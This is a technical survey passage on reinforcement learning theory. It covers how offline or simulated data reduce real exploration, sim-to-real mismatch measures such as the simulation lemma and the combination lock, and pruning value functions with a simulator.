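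Hy-Q needs offline data that cover a good policy. DISC-GOLF can use data with gaps, because optimism sends it to explore them. To analyse this, Tan and Xu split all combinations of state, action and step into two parts, X_off and X_on. They then measure the difficulty of each part separately:

- c_off compares candidates' squared residuals inside X_off along the path of any policy with the same residuals on the offline data. It is the largest such ratio, so it is small if the offline data cover X_off well.
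- c_on measures how much exploration X_on requires, in much the same way as the Bellman eluder dimension. With finitely many states and actions, it is at most about the number of state–action pairs in X_on at any one step.

With N_off offline episodes and N_on online ones, the regret is at most of order

√( β H⁴ N_on · (N_on / N_off) · c_off ) + √( β H⁴ N_on · c_on ).

The bound holds for every split, so the best split determines the guarantee, although the algorithm never computes one. If the offline data are useless, X_on can be the whole space, and the bound reduces to GOLF's. If offline data are plentiful, the first term vanishes and the bound depends only on exploring the part that the data missed.

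However, β still contains the log covering number of all of F. DISC-GOLF discards candidates, but the proof uses a single threshold that must work for every member of the original class. The proof therefore accounts for how the offline data reduce what is left to explore, but not for any reduction in log|F|.

The improvement is also measured against GOLF's own bound, which is loose in simple problems. With S states and A actions, the second term becomes √(H⁵SA · |X_on| · N_on), where |X_on| is the largest number of uncovered pairs at any step. The best online algorithms achieve about √(H³SA · N_on), so the new bound cannot beat them if any pair is uncovered. It can do better in linear problems, where d features describe the environment and the uncovered part spans d_on dimensions. The second term is then √(d · d_on · H⁵ · N_on), while no online learner can guarantee better than order √(d²H³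 · N_on). The hybrid bound is lower if d_on is below d/H². With 100 features and 5 steps, the offline data would have to leave at most 3 dimensions uncovered, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Tan and Xu ran two simulations. The first is a small forestry problem with 4 states and a 20-year horizon. Each year, the learner either cuts the forest or lets it grow, and fire destroys the forest with probability 0.1. They gave the learner 100 offline episodes from a bad, a random or an optimal policy. With data from the bad or random policy, the learner spent more of its online time in the part that the offline data covered poorly than a learner without offline data did. With data from the optimal policy, it spent less.

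The second simulation uses a reduced version of Tetris with a board six squares wide, 60 features, and 200 offline episodes of random play. Over 100 online episodes, the learner with offline data covered the feature space much faster than the learner without it.

In their simulations, Tan and Xu added offline data to two standard optimistic algorithms, UCBVI for the forest and LSVI-UCB for Tetris. They did not run DISC-GOLF, which requires too much computation. They report coverage rather than reward, so the simulations support the claim that offline data redirect exploration but do not measure how many episodes this saves.

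### Do offline data reduce the number of episodes?

For problems with finitely many states, *Policy Finetuning* and a later paper seem to give opposite answers. *Policy Finetuning* proves that a learner with access to a good reference policy still needs at least order

H³S · min{C*, A} / ε²

episodes in the worst case. Here C* is the density ratio κ for an optimal policy when the reference policy collects the data. In the hard problems, each state poses a separate choice among A actions, and the best action is always among the first C* of them (or among all A, if C* is larger). The reference policy plays those actions uniformly, so the learner must still try each of them enough times to tell them apart. Two simple strategies already match the bound: run only the reference policy and apply an offline method to the results, or ignore the reference policy and explore from scratch. Nothing in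 between can do better in the worst case.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, prove that a combination can beat both. Their measure of coverage, C*(σ), is the same ratio after leaving out the worst-covered states and actions, provided these account for at most a share σ of the optimal policy's visits. The learner finds a policy within ε of the best if, up to constants and logarithms,

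- the offline and online episodes together number at least H³S · C*(σ) / ε², and
- the online episodes alone number at least H³SA · min{Hσ, 1} / ε².

The method does not require σ as an input. It first estimates which states and actions each policy would visit and which ones the offline data contain. It then collects new data with two policies, one that imitates the offline data and one that explores widely. Finally, it applies a pessimistic offline algorithm to the offline and new data together.

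Suppose there are 100 actions and 10 steps, and the offline data miss 0.1% of the optimal policy's visits entirely but cover the rest well, with C*(σ) = 2. If one unit is H³S/ε² episodes, pure online learning needs 100 units, while the hybrid method needs about 2 units in total, of which about 1 is online. Pure offline learning fails however much data it has.

The results are compatible because they concern different problems. In this example C* is infinite, so the lower bound is also 100, but it applies to the hardest problem with that C*. In the hard problems, coverage is equally poor at every choice, so leaving out a few choices hardly lowers the ratio. Li and colleagues' method helps when coverage is good almost everywhere and poor in a small region. *Policy Finetuning* includes a positive result for one such case, where the reference policy is good up to some step and unreliable afterwards.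 The learner follows the policy to that step and explores from there.

The two papers also count episodes differently. The lower bound applies to the total number of episodes, including those that run the reference policy. If we can ignore the number of offline episodes, as we nearly can when they are simulated, the second of Li and colleagues' conditions matters most, and it requires very little when σ is tiny. So the lower bound does not imply that offline data from the right environment are useless when they are easy to collect.

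Li and colleagues' proof, however, requires at least order H¹⁸S¹⁴A¹⁴ online episodes, whatever the value of ε. Even with H, S and A all equal to 2, that is about 7 × 10¹³ episodes, so the result describes what happens at very high accuracy and can't be used to estimate how many episodes are needed in practice.

### The best data depend on the goal

*Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a general method that combines offline and online data in any algorithm that estimates each policy's value with a margin of error. During learning, the algorithm runs the policy with the highest estimated value plus margin, and at the end it returns the policy with the highest estimated value minus margin.

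The shortfall of the returned policy is then proportional to

1 / √( N_off / C + N_on ),

where C measures how much harder it is to evaluate the optimal policy from the offline data than to evaluate the policy that collected them. With 9,000 offline episodes, C = 3 and 1,000 online episodes, the learner does as well as if it had 4,000 online episodes, which halves the shortfall. Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form.

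Regret during learning has a similar formula, N_on / √(N_off / C′ + N_on), but C′ measures the offline data's coverage of noticeably sub-optimal policies. Offline data from an optimal policy can therefore be very useful for finding a good final policy while barely reducing regret.

Version spaces make this less surprising. If every first push of the puck in the offline data is hard, candidates that greatly overrate the soft push all remain in the set, and an optimistic learner has to make soft pushes until it has ruled them out. A pessimistic learner that only has to return a policy can choose the hard push immediately. Data from varied and even poor policies may therefore be more useful than expert data for narrowing the set before exploration, and a simulator can supply either kind.

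In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the offline data came from an optimal policy or from one of two increasingly random ones. The two test problems were a single-step choice among 100 actions and a three-step process with 5 states. In both, the optimal policy's data led to the best final policy but the highest regret of the three. In the three-step problem, that regret was slightly higher than with no offline data, because the learner concentrated on the actions that the data lacked.

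Poor data need not worsen the guarantee, because the learner still gets the online rate when C or C′ is very large. Hy-Q's bound, however, grows with its transfer coefficient. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) criticizes Hy-Q for this and also proves hybrid guarantees that fall back to the online rate.

### Other assumptions and other starting points

*Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) studies linear problems. Its bounds depend on the particular problem, which makes them hard to compare with worst-case results. Li and colleagues point out that the offline and online data together must cover the features that a whole class of policies would visit, a much stronger condition than covering one good policy. They calculate that with finitely many states the paper's bound becomes H⁷S²A²/ε², well above the H³SA/ε²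 of the best online methods.

Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning*, do not assume completeness. Instead, they give the learner a second function class, W, that must contain the ratio between the visit frequencies of any two candidate policies. The learner uses these ratios to reweight old records and estimate a candidate's average Bellman error along the path of a new policy. As in OLIVE, label noise cancels in the average. Their online algorithm, Glow, uses these estimates to build a version space and acts optimistically within it. The number of samples it needs depends on both log|F| and log|W|. Glow is computationally inefficient, so they also propose HyGlow, which uses offline data that cover a good policy. HyGlow comes from a general method that turns an offline algorithm into a hybrid one by calling it repeatedly on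 the growing dataset.

A learner might instead be given a value function and no data. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can be much less helpful. The paper constructs a family of linear problems and a single reference function that is within ζH of every problem's optimal Q-function at every state and action. When ε is small compared with ζH, a learner that knows the reference function still needs order H³d²/ε² episodes, as many as it would need from scratch. Restricting F to functions near the reference would not help, because the restricted set still contains the optimal Q-functions of all the problems the learner has to tell apart. Discarding candidates helps only if they would have taken many episodes to rule out online. The paper does show that the learner can use fewer episodes if the reference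 is either exactly right or wrong by at least a fixed margin at each state and action.

| Work | Setting | Coverage assumption | Guarantee | Must offline and online dynamics match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Policy Finetuning* | Finite states | Reference policy covers an optimal policy | At least H³S · min{C*, A}/ε² episodes in total, in the worst case | Yes |
| Wagenmaker and Pacchiano | Linear | Combined data cover a whole class of policies | Problem-dependent; H⁷S²A²/ε² for finite states | Yes |
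| Li and colleagues | Finite states | All but a share σ of the optimal policy's visits | Online episodes fall with σ, after a large entry cost | Yes |
| Tan and Xu | General, with completeness | None; gaps are left to exploration | Online part of the regret depends on the uncovered part | Yes |
| Amortila and colleagues (HyGlow) | General, with density ratios | A good policy | Near-optimal policy without completeness | Yes |
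| Huang and colleagues | General recipe | None; poor coverage reduces the gain | Offline episodes count as N_off/C online ones | Yes |
| Li and Zhang | Linear (lower bound) | None; reference function near the optimum | No saving in the worst case | No, the learner receives no offline data |

All methods that use offline records need matching dynamics, for the same reason as Hy-Q. Wu and colleagues, among others, have since studied shifted dynamics. A mismatch is especially dangerous for a version space. If the offline hard pushes came from the simulator with too much friction, each record would add 0.0225 to the excess loss of the correct value, 0.8. After about 200 such records, the threshold meant to remove the wrong candidate would remove the correct one.

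## Measuring the gap between simulator and reality

A version space built from simulated data needs a threshold loose enough to keep the correct function, and how loose depends on how wrong the simulator is. Wagenmaker and colleagues use the mismatch ε_sim, and assume that, for every step h, state s and action a,

‖ Pₕ^real(· | s, a) − Pₕ^sim(· | s, a) ‖_TV ≤ ε_sim.

The total-variation distance on the left is half the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. For the puck's hard first push, the two probabilities differ by 0.3 for near and by 0.3 for far, so the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

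The distance also limits errors in value. If a function of the next state takes values in an interval of width w, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most w times the distance. The puck's step-2 values are 1 and 0.5, so w is 0.5 and the limit is 0.15. The error in the simulated value of a hard push is exactly 0.15.

The assumption covers only errors in the transition probabilities. It excludes visual differences, such as a simulated camera image that looks unlike a real one, because the states are the same in both environments. It also excludes missing state variables. If friction depends on the table's temperature and the state does not include temperature, the real next state depends on more than s and a, so P^real(· | s, a) is not a fixed distribution. Zhong, Deshmukh and Scott (2019), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning without Real-World Feedback*, study the opposite case,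 in which the simulators and reality have the same transitions but different observations and rewards.

### The simulation lemma

The classic use of such an assumption is to bound the loss from direct transfer, or running the simulator's best policy in the real environment. This bound is known as the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove it by working backwards from the last step. For any policy π, let Δₕ be the largest difference between its real and simulated Q-functions at step h.

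1. At step H, the reward is the same in both environments and nothing follows, so Δ_H = 0.
2. At an earlier step, the next state has a different distribution in each environment. Since an episode earns at most H, this changes the Q-function by at most Hε_sim.
3. The values from the next step onwards also differ, by at most Δₕ₊₁. So Δₕ ≤ Hε_sim + Δₕ₊₁, and adding up the steps gives Δ₁ ≤ H²ε_sim.

Now compare the best real policy with the best simulated one. The best real policy earns at most H²ε_sim more in reality than in the simulator. In the simulator, it earns no more than the simulator's best policy. That policy in turn earns at most H²ε_sim less in reality than in the simulator. Direct transfer therefore loses at most

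2H²ε_sim.

With H = 10 and ε_sim = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a maximum return of 10. This bound grows with the square of the horizon. When ε_sim reaches 1/(2H), or 0.05 for ten steps, the bound reaches the maximum return and becomes uninformative. For the puck, the bound is 2.4, although the actual loss is 0.1.

Part of this looseness comes from the proof, which counts a fresh disagreement at every step. But once a real run and a simulated run have separated, they cannot separate again. If we draw the two runs together so that they share a next state as often as possible, they still agree at step h with probability at least (1 − ε_sim)ʰ⁻¹. A policy's real and simulated values therefore differ by at most

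Σₕ [ 1 − (1 − ε_sim)ʰ⁻¹ ],

which is about 0.045 in the ten-step example, so direct transfer loses at most 0.09. This bound on the difference in value cannot be improved in general. Imagine an arm that earns 1 per step until it breaks, and that breaks with probability ε_sim after each step in reality but never in the simulator. Its two values differ by exactly this sum. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, also derive a bound that is tight, including its constants, and that grows more slowly than in proportion to the transition error.

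The penalty can remain after fitting the simulator to real data. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses a learner that fits a distribution over simulators to real data. If no such distribution matches reality, the bound on the policy's shortfall includes 4H² times the remaining total-variation distance. More data reduce that distance only to the smallest value the family of simulators allows.

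The same proof limits how much a policy's probability of visiting a given set of states and actions can differ between the simulator and reality. If the reward is 1 for being in that set at step h, and 0 otherwise, the policy's value is its probability of visiting the set at that step. The total reward is now at most 1, so the real and simulated probabilities differ by at most Hε_sim.

### Errors that matter and errors that do not

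Because ε_sim is a maximum over all states and actions, it can be large even when the simulator's errors do little harm. Suppose the arm has a third option for its first push, a flick. In reality, a flick always knocks the puck off the table, and the second push then earns nothing. The simulator is right about hard and soft pushes but wrongly predicts that a flick leaves the puck far from the goal. Then ε_sim is 1, its largest possible value, but the simulated value of a flick is only 0.5, so the simulator's best policy still pushes hard and loses nothing.

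If the simulator instead predicts that a flick leaves the puck near the goal, ε_sim is again 1. But a flick now appears to be worth 1, so a learner that copies the simulator's best policy earns 0 instead of 0.8. An error in a place that good policies avoid is harmless only if the simulator's best policy avoids that place too.

The average transition error can distinguish these cases. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) bounds the difference between a policy's real and simulated values by this error, averaged over the states and actions the policy encounters in reality. For direct transfer to work, the average has to be small for both the policy that is best in reality and the policy that is best in the simulator. When the simulator places the flicked puck far away, neither policy flicks, so both averages are zero.

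Total variation also ignores how far apart two states are. If a real push always moves the puck 101 mm and a simulated one always moves it 100 mm, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the real puck had left the table. If both pushes also have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 mm, the distance falls to about 0.08. *PolySim* (2025), which trains humanoid robots in several simulators at once, uses the Wasserstein distance instead. This measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it is 1 mm with or without the random errors. It is a good guide to errors in value only if nearby states have similar values.

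Even when ε_sim is small, the simulator can mislead about which actions behave alike. Wagenmaker and colleagues give a two-step example with four actions. In the simulator, a₁ always keeps the learner in the start state, and each of the other three leads with probability 1/2 to a state with reward 1. Two features therefore describe the simulator completely, one for a₁ and one shared by the other three. A policy that plays a₁ and a₄ equally often covers both features.

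In reality, one of the other actions is slightly better and succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε_sim. This action is a₂ in one version of the problem and a₃ in another. The policy that covered the simulator plays neither, so the learner cannot tell which version is real from that policy's data, however much it collects. It must therefore lose at least ε_sim/2 on average in one of the versions. Wagenmaker and colleagues state a bound of ε_sim, but a learner that picks a₂ or a₃ at random loses only half of that. Their method adds random actions when it explores the real environment because the simulator policy alone may miss the better action.

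### The combination lock

Direct transfer is accurate to within a multiple of ε_sim. Wagenmaker and colleagues use a variant of the combination lock to show that reducing the error further can take exponentially many real episodes, even if the learner adds random actions. Their lock has two states, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Every episode starts in s₁.

- Before step H − 1, action a₁ keeps the learner in s₁ and a₂ sends it to s₂.
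- State s₂ has no exit and no rewards.
- Either action in s₁ at step H earns 1.
- Giving up early, by playing a₂ in s₁ at a step h before H − 1, earns 1/2 + ε_sim(1/2 − h/(4H)). This is slightly more than a half, and the earlier the learner gives up, the more it earns.

(The paper also pays the reward for a₂ at step H − 1, but then a₂ would be the best action there in both versions below, contrary to the paper's own description.)

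The simulator and two possible versions of reality differ only in s₁ at step H − 1, the junction. The probability of remaining in s₁ from there is as follows:

| Action at the junction | Simulator | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 + ε_sim | 1/2 − ε_sim |
| a₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε_sim | 1/2 + ε_sim |

In the simulator, playing a₁ all the way to the junction is worth 1/2, so the best policy deviates at the first step, which is worth about 1/2 + ε_sim/2. In reality, the best policy plays a₁ until the junction and then chooses the better action, which is worth 1/2 + ε_sim. Direct transfer therefore loses about ε_sim/2. To do better, the learner must find out which version is real. This requires data from the junction, which it can reach only by playing a₁ at each of the first H − 2 steps.

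**Direct transfer with random actions.** A learner that follows the simulator's best policy, but with probability ζ at each step picks an action uniformly at random, plays a₁ with probability ζ/2 and reaches the junction with probability (ζ/2)ᴴ⁻². With H = 20, it reaches the junction once in about 262,000 episodes if it plays completely at random (ζ = 1), and once in about 2.6 × 10²³ episodes if ζ = 0.1.

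Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least on the order of 2ᴴ episodes to bring its expected loss below ε_sim/32 in both versions. This holds for any method of analysing the data, because the two versions produce identical data except at the junction. When ε_sim is small, the learner must also visit the junction many times, since telling a probability of 1/2 + ε_sim from 1/2 − ε_sim takes on the order of 1/ε_sim² visits.

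In naive exploration without a simulator, the learner reruns fitted Q-iteration after every episode and follows the greedy policy, again with some random actions. It begins with one record of each action in each state and step. With probability 1/4 − ε_sim², both junction records end in s₂. Holding out then appears to be worth nothing, so the greedy policy gives up. The learner can correct this mistake only by returning to the junction, and random actions take it there with probability at most 1/2ᴴ⁻² per episode.

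For this case, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least on the order of 2^(H/2) episodes. The exponent is H/2 rather than H because the proof allows for a learner that, once it has found the junction, returns to it in every episode. The expected number of visits in T episodes could then be as high as order T²/2ᴴ. But a learner that has never reached the junction cannot tell the versions apart, and its chance of reaching it within T episodes is at most T/2ᴴ⁻², so this lock also requires on the order of 2ᴴ episodes.

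The simulator is exactly right before the junction, so a policy trained in it to reach the junction will always do so in reality. This is how exploratory policies solve the lock. Simulated data can eliminate a candidate that assigns holding out a value of 0, but discarding candidates would not be enough. The correct functions for the two versions are equally far from the simulator's, so any radius that keeps one also keeps the other.

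### Counting the places where the simulator is wrong

Some simulators are exact almost everywhere but badly wrong in a few places. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, Jiang (2018) measures the gap by K, the number of state–action pairs for which the total-variation distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions exceeds a tolerance ξ. The aim is for the number of real episodes needed to depend on K but not on the total number of states and actions.

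This is impossible without further assumptions. In Jiang's example, a wall of obstacles separates the learner from the goal. One obstacle is really a gate, and running into any other ends the episode. If the simulator has no gate, it is wrong about only one state-action pair, but the learner must still try the obstacles one by one. A simulator with a gate in the wrong place is wrong about two pairs and is just as useless, because the learner could have guessed a location itself.

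Jiang therefore assumes that the simulator always remains optimistic. If we correct any subset of its wrong pairs, its best value must still be at least the best real value. The simulator with the misplaced gate fails this test, since correcting the false gate leaves no way through. Under the assumption, the learner can repair the simulator as it goes:

1. Run the simulator's best policy in the real environment, and stop if it earns roughly what the simulator predicts.
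2. Otherwise, keep running it until some state–action pair has enough real records.
3. Replace the simulator's probabilities for that pair with the observed frequencies, and start again.

If the total reward is at most 1, this takes K(K + log(1/δ))H⁴/ε³ episodes, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Jiang also gives a version for simulators that the learner cannot edit. It ends a simulated episode on reaching a state-action pair where the simulator is known to be wrong. This reduces H⁴ to H² but rules out any route through those pairs, even a good one.

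Counting the simulator's errors works better when it has a few isolated faults than when it is slightly wrong everywhere. The repair method sets the error threshold ξ to ε/(10H²), which is 0.0001 for a horizon H of ten steps and an accuracy ε of 0.1. A slightly wrong friction coefficient could change almost every contact by more than that, which would make the error count K enormous. Jiang acknowledges that a small K may be unrealistic in a large state space.

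Jiang also proves that the learner cannot achieve this goal if it collects all its real data without using the simulator, even when the simulator is optimistic. This result does not apply to methods that explore with policies trained in the simulator, because the simulator influences which data they collect.

### Measuring errors through value functions

To count only errors that change the value of what follows, take a function g of the next state and define the value error of a state–action pair as

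d_g(s, a) = | E_real[g(s′)] − E_sim[g(s′)] |.

Jiang uses this to relax the definition of a wrong state-action pair, and gives an example with K actions. In the real environment, each action leads at random to one of two equally valuable tasks, but in the simulator it always leads to the first. All K pairs are wrong when measured by total variation, but none has a value error under the relevant value functions.

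Value errors also give a tighter simulation lemma. Jiang shows that a policy's real and simulated values differ by at most the total value error along its real path, where g is the policy's simulated value function. If we keep the signs of the errors, their total equals the difference exactly. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses an identity of this kind to study policies that must keep an expected cost below a limit. In that setting, the gap increases the amount of data required only when the simulator underestimates the cost.

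The same errors look quite different depending on the measure. In the table, value errors are calculated from the best real values at the next step, and a pair counts as wrong if its distance is above zero.

| Simulator's only error | ε_sim | Wrong pairs | Largest value error | Loss from direct transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much friction on hard pushes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Flicked puck lands far instead of off the table | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
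| Flicked puck lands near instead of off the table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Combination lock | ε_sim | 2 | ε_sim | about ε_sim/2 |
| Missing gate, with a reward of 1 behind it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Which measure suits pruning

Discarding candidates raises a different question from direct transfer. Suppose regression on real data has already produced a function fₕ₊₁ for the next step. The correct target for step h is then T_real fₕ₊₁, and the learner must not discard it. With plentiful simulated data, the simulator's own fit is T_sim fₕ₊₁. The rewards cancel, so the mean squared difference between these two functions is the average of

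d_g(s, a)², where g(s′) = max over a′ of fₕ₊₁(s′, a′),

over the simulated records. The radius γ must be at least this large. The natural measure for pruning is therefore the value error, squared and averaged over the simulated data. It has to be small for every fₕ₊₁ that the real regression might produce, not only for the optimal one.

The uniform assumption gives one limit that holds for all these functions. If values lie between 0 and V_max, the average is at most V_max²ε_sim², whatever data the simulator generates. However, the resulting radius is looser. For the puck, V_max is 1.1 and the limit is about 0.11, while the true figure is about 0.011 if half the simulated first pushes are hard. A candidate that values a hard push at 0.4 and is otherwise right about the simulator lies at a distance of 0.031, so the looser radius keeps it even though the tighter one would remove it.

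The learner's potential gain from using value errors depends on F. If F is rich enough to assign V_max to any set of next states and 0 to the rest, the largest value error at each pair is exactly V_max times the total-variation distance. A smaller class may contain no function that is sensitive to the simulator's mistakes. Total variation is cautious but requires no knowledge of F, which makes it convenient for a general theorem.

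Jiang's count is less suitable because it does not limit the size of each error. The radius must allow for errors as large as V_max at all K pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the simulated data. Suppose the simulator has no gate, its data include each of N obstacles equally often, and a gate would be worth 1. The correct function differs from the simulator's at one obstacle, so its mean squared difference is 1/N. Every function that places the gate at a different obstacle has the same mean squared difference. A radius that keeps the correct function therefore keeps all N functions, and the learner still has to try the obstacles in reality.

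## Discarding value functions that the simulator contradicts

Wagenmaker and colleagues add a constraint based on the radius γ to fitted Q-iteration. At each step, the algorithm chooses the function that best fits the real data from among those close to the function fitted to simulator data.

### Two regressions at each step

The learner starts with a set of simulated records, a radius γ, and T real episodes that it has collected with exploratory policies. It then works backwards, as in ordinary fitted Q-iteration, but runs two regressions at each step h:

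1. Fit f̃ₕ to the simulated records by ordinary least squares, with the usual labels computed from f̂ₕ₊₁.
2. Fit f̂ₕ to the real records by least squares, with labels from the same f̂ₕ₊₁, but consider only functions f in Fₕ that satisfy

(1/n) Σ ( f(s, a) − f̃ₕ(s, a) )² ≤ γ,

where the sum runs over the n simulated records for step h. The paper labels this second regression problem B.1. After step 1, the learner returns the greedy policy of f̂.

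The function f̃ₕ serves only as the centre of the constraint. The second regression uses no simulated labels, so the simulator has no effect on the estimate if the best fit to the real data satisfies the constraint. When Hy-Q pools simulated and real records, the simulated records affect every estimate, however good the real data are.

Both regressions must use the same next-step function, f̂ₕ₊₁. With plentiful simulated data, the correct target T_real f̂ₕ₊₁ and the simulator's fit f̃ₕ then differ by at most V_max·ε_sim, the error from a single transition. If the simulator's regression instead used its own next-step fit, f̃ₕ₊₁, in its labels, the errors from later steps would add up. At the first of ten steps, the two functions could be nine times as far apart, so the radius, a squared distance, would have to be 81 times as large.

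The shared labels also prevent the learner from finishing pruning before it has real data, because the centre of the constraint at step h depends on f̂ₕ₊₁. However, the learner can use the simulator in advance to determine which functions for step h are compatible with which functions for step h + 1.

### A worked example

Suppose the arm makes one push, and the next-step value is 1 if the puck goes into the goal and 0 if it misses. The push succeeds with probability 0.80 in the simulator and 0.75 in reality, so ε_sim is 0.05. The 101 candidates for the value of the push are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. With many simulated pushes, f̃ is 0.80, and a candidate v survives if (v − 0.80)² is at most γ.

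| Radius γ | In terms of ε_sim, with V_max = 1 | Surviving values | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 10 ε_sim² | 0.65 to 0.95 | 31 |
| 0.005 | 2 ε_sim² | 0.73 to 0.87 | 15 |
| 0.0025 | ε_sim² | 0.75 to 0.85 | 11 |
| 0.002 | 0.8 ε_sim² | 0.76 to 0.84 | 9 |

The squared distance between the correct value and the simulator's fit is 0.0025, so any radius γ below 0.0025 discards the correct value. With γ = 0.002, the best remaining candidate is 0.76, and no amount of real data can remove its error of 0.01.

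More simulated data cannot remove it either. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) proves that some error of this kind is unavoidable in a related problem, online prediction with an imperfect simulator. Even a learner that knows the simulator's distribution completely has worst-case regret that grows linearly with a measure of the mismatch.

The constraint is an average over the simulated records, so its strength depends on what they contain. If only a quarter of the records are pushes, and all candidates agree on the rest, an error in the value of a push counts a quarter as much. A radius of 0.025 then keeps every value from 0.49 to 1, or 52 candidates instead of 31. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore collect the simulated data with a procedure designed to cover every part of the feature space that simulated policies can reach.

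### Which functions survive

For general classes, the learner needs a radius of at least 2V_max²ε_sim² plus terms that shrink as the simulated dataset grows. With high probability, the correct target then satisfies the constraint at every step, and the fitted f̂ belongs to the set of functions f in F with

E_sim[ ( fₕ(s, a) − (T_sim fₕ₊₁)(s, a) )² ] ≤ 2γ at every step h,

where the average is over the distribution of the simulated data. In other words, the survivors are nearly Bellman-consistent in the simulator. The factor of 2 leaves room for sampling error. In the example with γ = 0.025, it raises the number of candidates that the proof must count from 31 to 43.

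This condition restricts how the values at one step relate to those at the next, and small departures can add up over an episode. The real optimal Q-function can therefore differ from the simulator's optimal Q-function by as much as H²ε_sim and still satisfy the condition, because its simulated Bellman residual is at most V_max·ε_sim at each step.

The real data then only have to distinguish between the survivors. If the exploratory policies cover the real environment well enough, the shortfall of the final policy is, apart from a small coverage error, proportional to

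√( log(H|F̃|/δ) / T ),

where F̃ is the restricted set. The full class F no longer appears.

Theorem 3 of the paper combines this result with a guarantee for the exploratory policies. The learner finds a policy within ε of the best if the number of real episodes is at least

T = Õ( (d²H¹⁶/ε⁸) · log(H|F̃|/δ) ).

This is the bound from the main theorem with |F̃| in place of |F|. The restricted set F̃ contains every f whose average simulated residual, when squared, is at most α·ε_sim² at every step along the path of every policy. The factor α is of order AdH³ times logarithmic terms, where A is the number of actions. It depends on the size of the full class only through log log |F|.

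The theorem also requires ε_sim to be at most λ/(64dHA³), where λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily simulated policies can reach every direction of the feature space. The limit is therefore at most 1/64, or about 0.016. The push example has a mismatch of 0.05, which exceeds this limit, so it illustrates only the pruning step.

Theorem 3's version of the restricted set is much looser than the constraint that the algorithm imposes. For Wagenmaker and colleagues' combination lock with ten steps, the theorem applies only if ε_sim is at most 1/81,920. At the largest mismatch allowed, the algorithm's constraint keeps only functions within about 0.0005 of the simulator's fit in root mean square, on a value scale from 0 to 10. But with the constants from the supporting lemma, log|F| = 100 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's set includes functions with average residuals of up to about 4. (The lemma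 omits a square on one logarithmic factor. Restoring it raises the limit above 10, so the set becomes the whole of F.) The version with 2γ therefore better indicates what the simulator can eliminate.

### Working without knowing the mismatch

The right radius depends on ε_sim, which the learner does not know. Wagenmaker and colleagues' solution is to try a series of guesses: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For each guess g, the learner

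1. sets γ = 10V_max²g² and collects new simulated data,
2. collects new real data with the exploratory policies and runs the two regressions at every step, and
3. runs the resulting policy in the real environment and records its average return.

It then returns the policy with the highest average. The number of guesses, ι, is of order log₂(V_max·AdH/ε), and each guess gets an equal share of the real episodes.

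In the push example, the first few guesses give the following results.

| Guess for ε_sim | Radius γ | Surviving values | Number | Keeps 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 to 1 | 101 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.01 to 1 | 100 | Yes |
| 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.41 to 1 | 60 | Yes |
| 0.0625 | 0.039 | 0.61 to 0.99 | 39 | Yes |
| 0.031 | 0.0098 | 0.71 to 0.89 | 19 | Yes |
| 0.016 | 0.0024 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 9 | No |
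| 0.008 | 0.0006 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 5 | No |

If the series continues far enough, one of the guesses lies between ε_sim and 2ε_sim; here it is 0.0625. Its radius is large enough to keep the correct function and at most four times the radius the algorithm would use if ε_sim were known. The guarantee relies on this guess. Larger guesses also keep the correct function but eliminate fewer candidates. Smaller guesses may eliminate the correct function, and this error can't be detected from the simulated data.

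The real test can detect such a failure if it affects the policy. Suppose the arm can also skip the push and collect a guaranteed reward of 0.77. Skipping is better because a real push is worth only 0.75. With enough real data, the first five guesses lead to an estimate of 0.75. The sixth discards the correct value and leads to an estimate of 0.76, which is still below 0.77, so all six policies skip. The seventh guess leaves no value below 0.78, so its policy pushes. Testing the policies shows that pushing earns less, but reliably detecting the difference of 0.02 takes around two thousand real pushes.

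If the simulator is nearly perfect, ε_sim may be smaller than every guess. The last radius is then so small that f̂ is close to the simulator's optimal Q-function, and f̂'s policy is nearly optimal in the simulator. By the simulation lemma, that policy is also nearly optimal in the real environment.

Results on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses from one set of actions, suggest that the learner needs some knowledge of the mismatch. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (2024) proves that without a non-trivial bound on the difference between offline and online rewards, no policy can outperform UCB, a standard method that ignores the offline data. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise assumes a known bound for each action and describes it as information-theoretically necessary. Wagenmaker and colleagues'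 learner does not need ε_sim as an input, but Theorem 3 still assumes that ε_sim is below a fixed limit.

### How much the restriction saves

The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, |F|. Cutting the candidates for the push from 101 to 31 lowers log|F| from 4.6 to 3.4, or by about 26%. The bound also contains the confidence level δ, which the simulator doesn't affect. With δ = 0.05, log(|F|/δ) falls from 7.6 to 6.4, or by 16%.

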